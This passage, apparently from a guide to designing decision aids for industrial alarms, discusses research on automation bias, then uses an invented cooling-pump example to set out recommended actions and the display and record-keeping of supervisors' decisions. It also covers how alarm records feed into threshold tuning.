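The earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues review mostly give reason for caution. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft made correct decisions more often with accurate aids, but did worse than unaided pilots when the aids were wrong, especially if the aid recommended an action. A study of military command decisions had a similar result. In a third study, however, people checked more when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it, possibly because the veto gave them a fixed period to check.

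Manzey and colleagues suggest that automation recommend actions but leave people to carry them out, as a compromise between performance and preserving skill. Their results give little reason to prefer this to a diagnosis alone, since the two aids performed almost identically. But the students had trained on every fault for hours just before the experiment. A supervisor who has not started the standby pump for a year might benefit more from a reminder of what to do.

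A recommendation is safest when it does not depend on a single diagnosis. Even when outlet pressure is low, the chance of a fault in the pump or its intake is about 60%, well below the rough break-even figure. "Clear the intake" would be a poor recommendation because it helps with only one possible cause, whereas starting the standby pump helps with several.

### The pump's options

The options below use invented times, and assume that the plant will shut down at 15:25 if nobody acts.

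| Option | Start by | If the pump or intake is failing | If the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the standby pump | 15:20 | Restores the flow in 5 minutes | Wastes some electricity | Stop the standby pump |
| Reduce the cooling load | 15:05 | Lets the plant run on less water after 20 minutes | Loses some production | Restore the load |
| Keep monitoring | | Plant shuts down at 15:25 | Costs nothing | Start the standby pump by 15:20; a shutdown takes hours to reverse |

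The last row shows that waiting is also a decision, and that it can be undone only until the deadline. The permanently visible entries are shorter:

| Field | When shown | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Time margin | Always | Shutdown at about 15:25; start the standby pump by 15:20 |
| Automatic response | Always | None so far; automation will not restore the flow and will shut the plant down at 20% |
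| Control | Always | Standby pump: control room. Valve: automatic |
| Recommended action | Always | Start the standby pump; suits any fault in the pump or intake |
| Recent changes | After an absence | Flow, pressure and motor current falling; no commands given |
| Other options | On request | The table of options |

The recommendation should appear below the outlet pressure, so the supervisor reads the evidence first. If the standby pump is out of service, the software must withdraw the recommendation at once.

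### Recording the decision

The software should store what the supervisor decided, when and why, and what the screen showed at that moment. Without a record of the screen, a reviewer who knows how the event ended may blame the supervisor for overlooking information that the screen did not show. The supervisor can choose the reason from a short list and add a comment after the event, since typing during it would use up the time left to act.

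The record needs a separate entry for the eventual cause, because an intervention can hide it. If the supervisor starts the standby pump and the flow recovers, nobody will see whether the main pump would have failed. Someone must inspect the main pump before the alarm can be recorded as true or false. The record must also distinguish dismissed alarms from false ones, because a supervisor may dismiss a true alarm, as the analysts did at Marshall.

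Engineers can use these records to review the threshold. Of the pump's 120 past alarms, 70 had scores between 5 and 6, and 2 of those were real faults. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would save 7,000 dollars by avoiding 70 checks at 100 dollars each, but missing the two faults could lead to two shutdowns that cost 240,000 dollars each. On these figures, the threshold should stay at 5. If supervisors have too many alarms to check, the engineers could use a quieter signal for alarms with low scores and normal outlet pressure.

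Careless record-keeping could reverse this conclusion. Suppose supervisors had dismissed those two real alarms without investigating, and the software had stored them as false. The record would show 70 false alarms and no faults, so raising the threshold would seem to miss no faults. Scores between 5 and 6 would then trigger no alarm, and engineers could never discover the mistake from the alarm record. The software should therefore keep storing scores below the new threshold, so that engineers can compare them with later inspection results. An engineer should also approve each change, because software that adjusted the threshold after every dismissal would gradually stop raising alarms about whatever supervisors tend to ignore.

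For the pump, the finished record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | 14:10, flow about 10% below expected |
| Supervisor opened the record | 14:25, flow 12% below expected |
| Information on the screen | Saved copy, including outlet pressure 21% low |
| Decision | 14:30, started the standby pump |
| Reason | Low pressure fits a fault in the pump or its intake |
| Immediate result | Flow normal at 14:35 |
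| Cause found | Debris in the intake, confirmed by inspection at 16:40 |
| Classification | Real fault; added to the cases used for the confidence entry |
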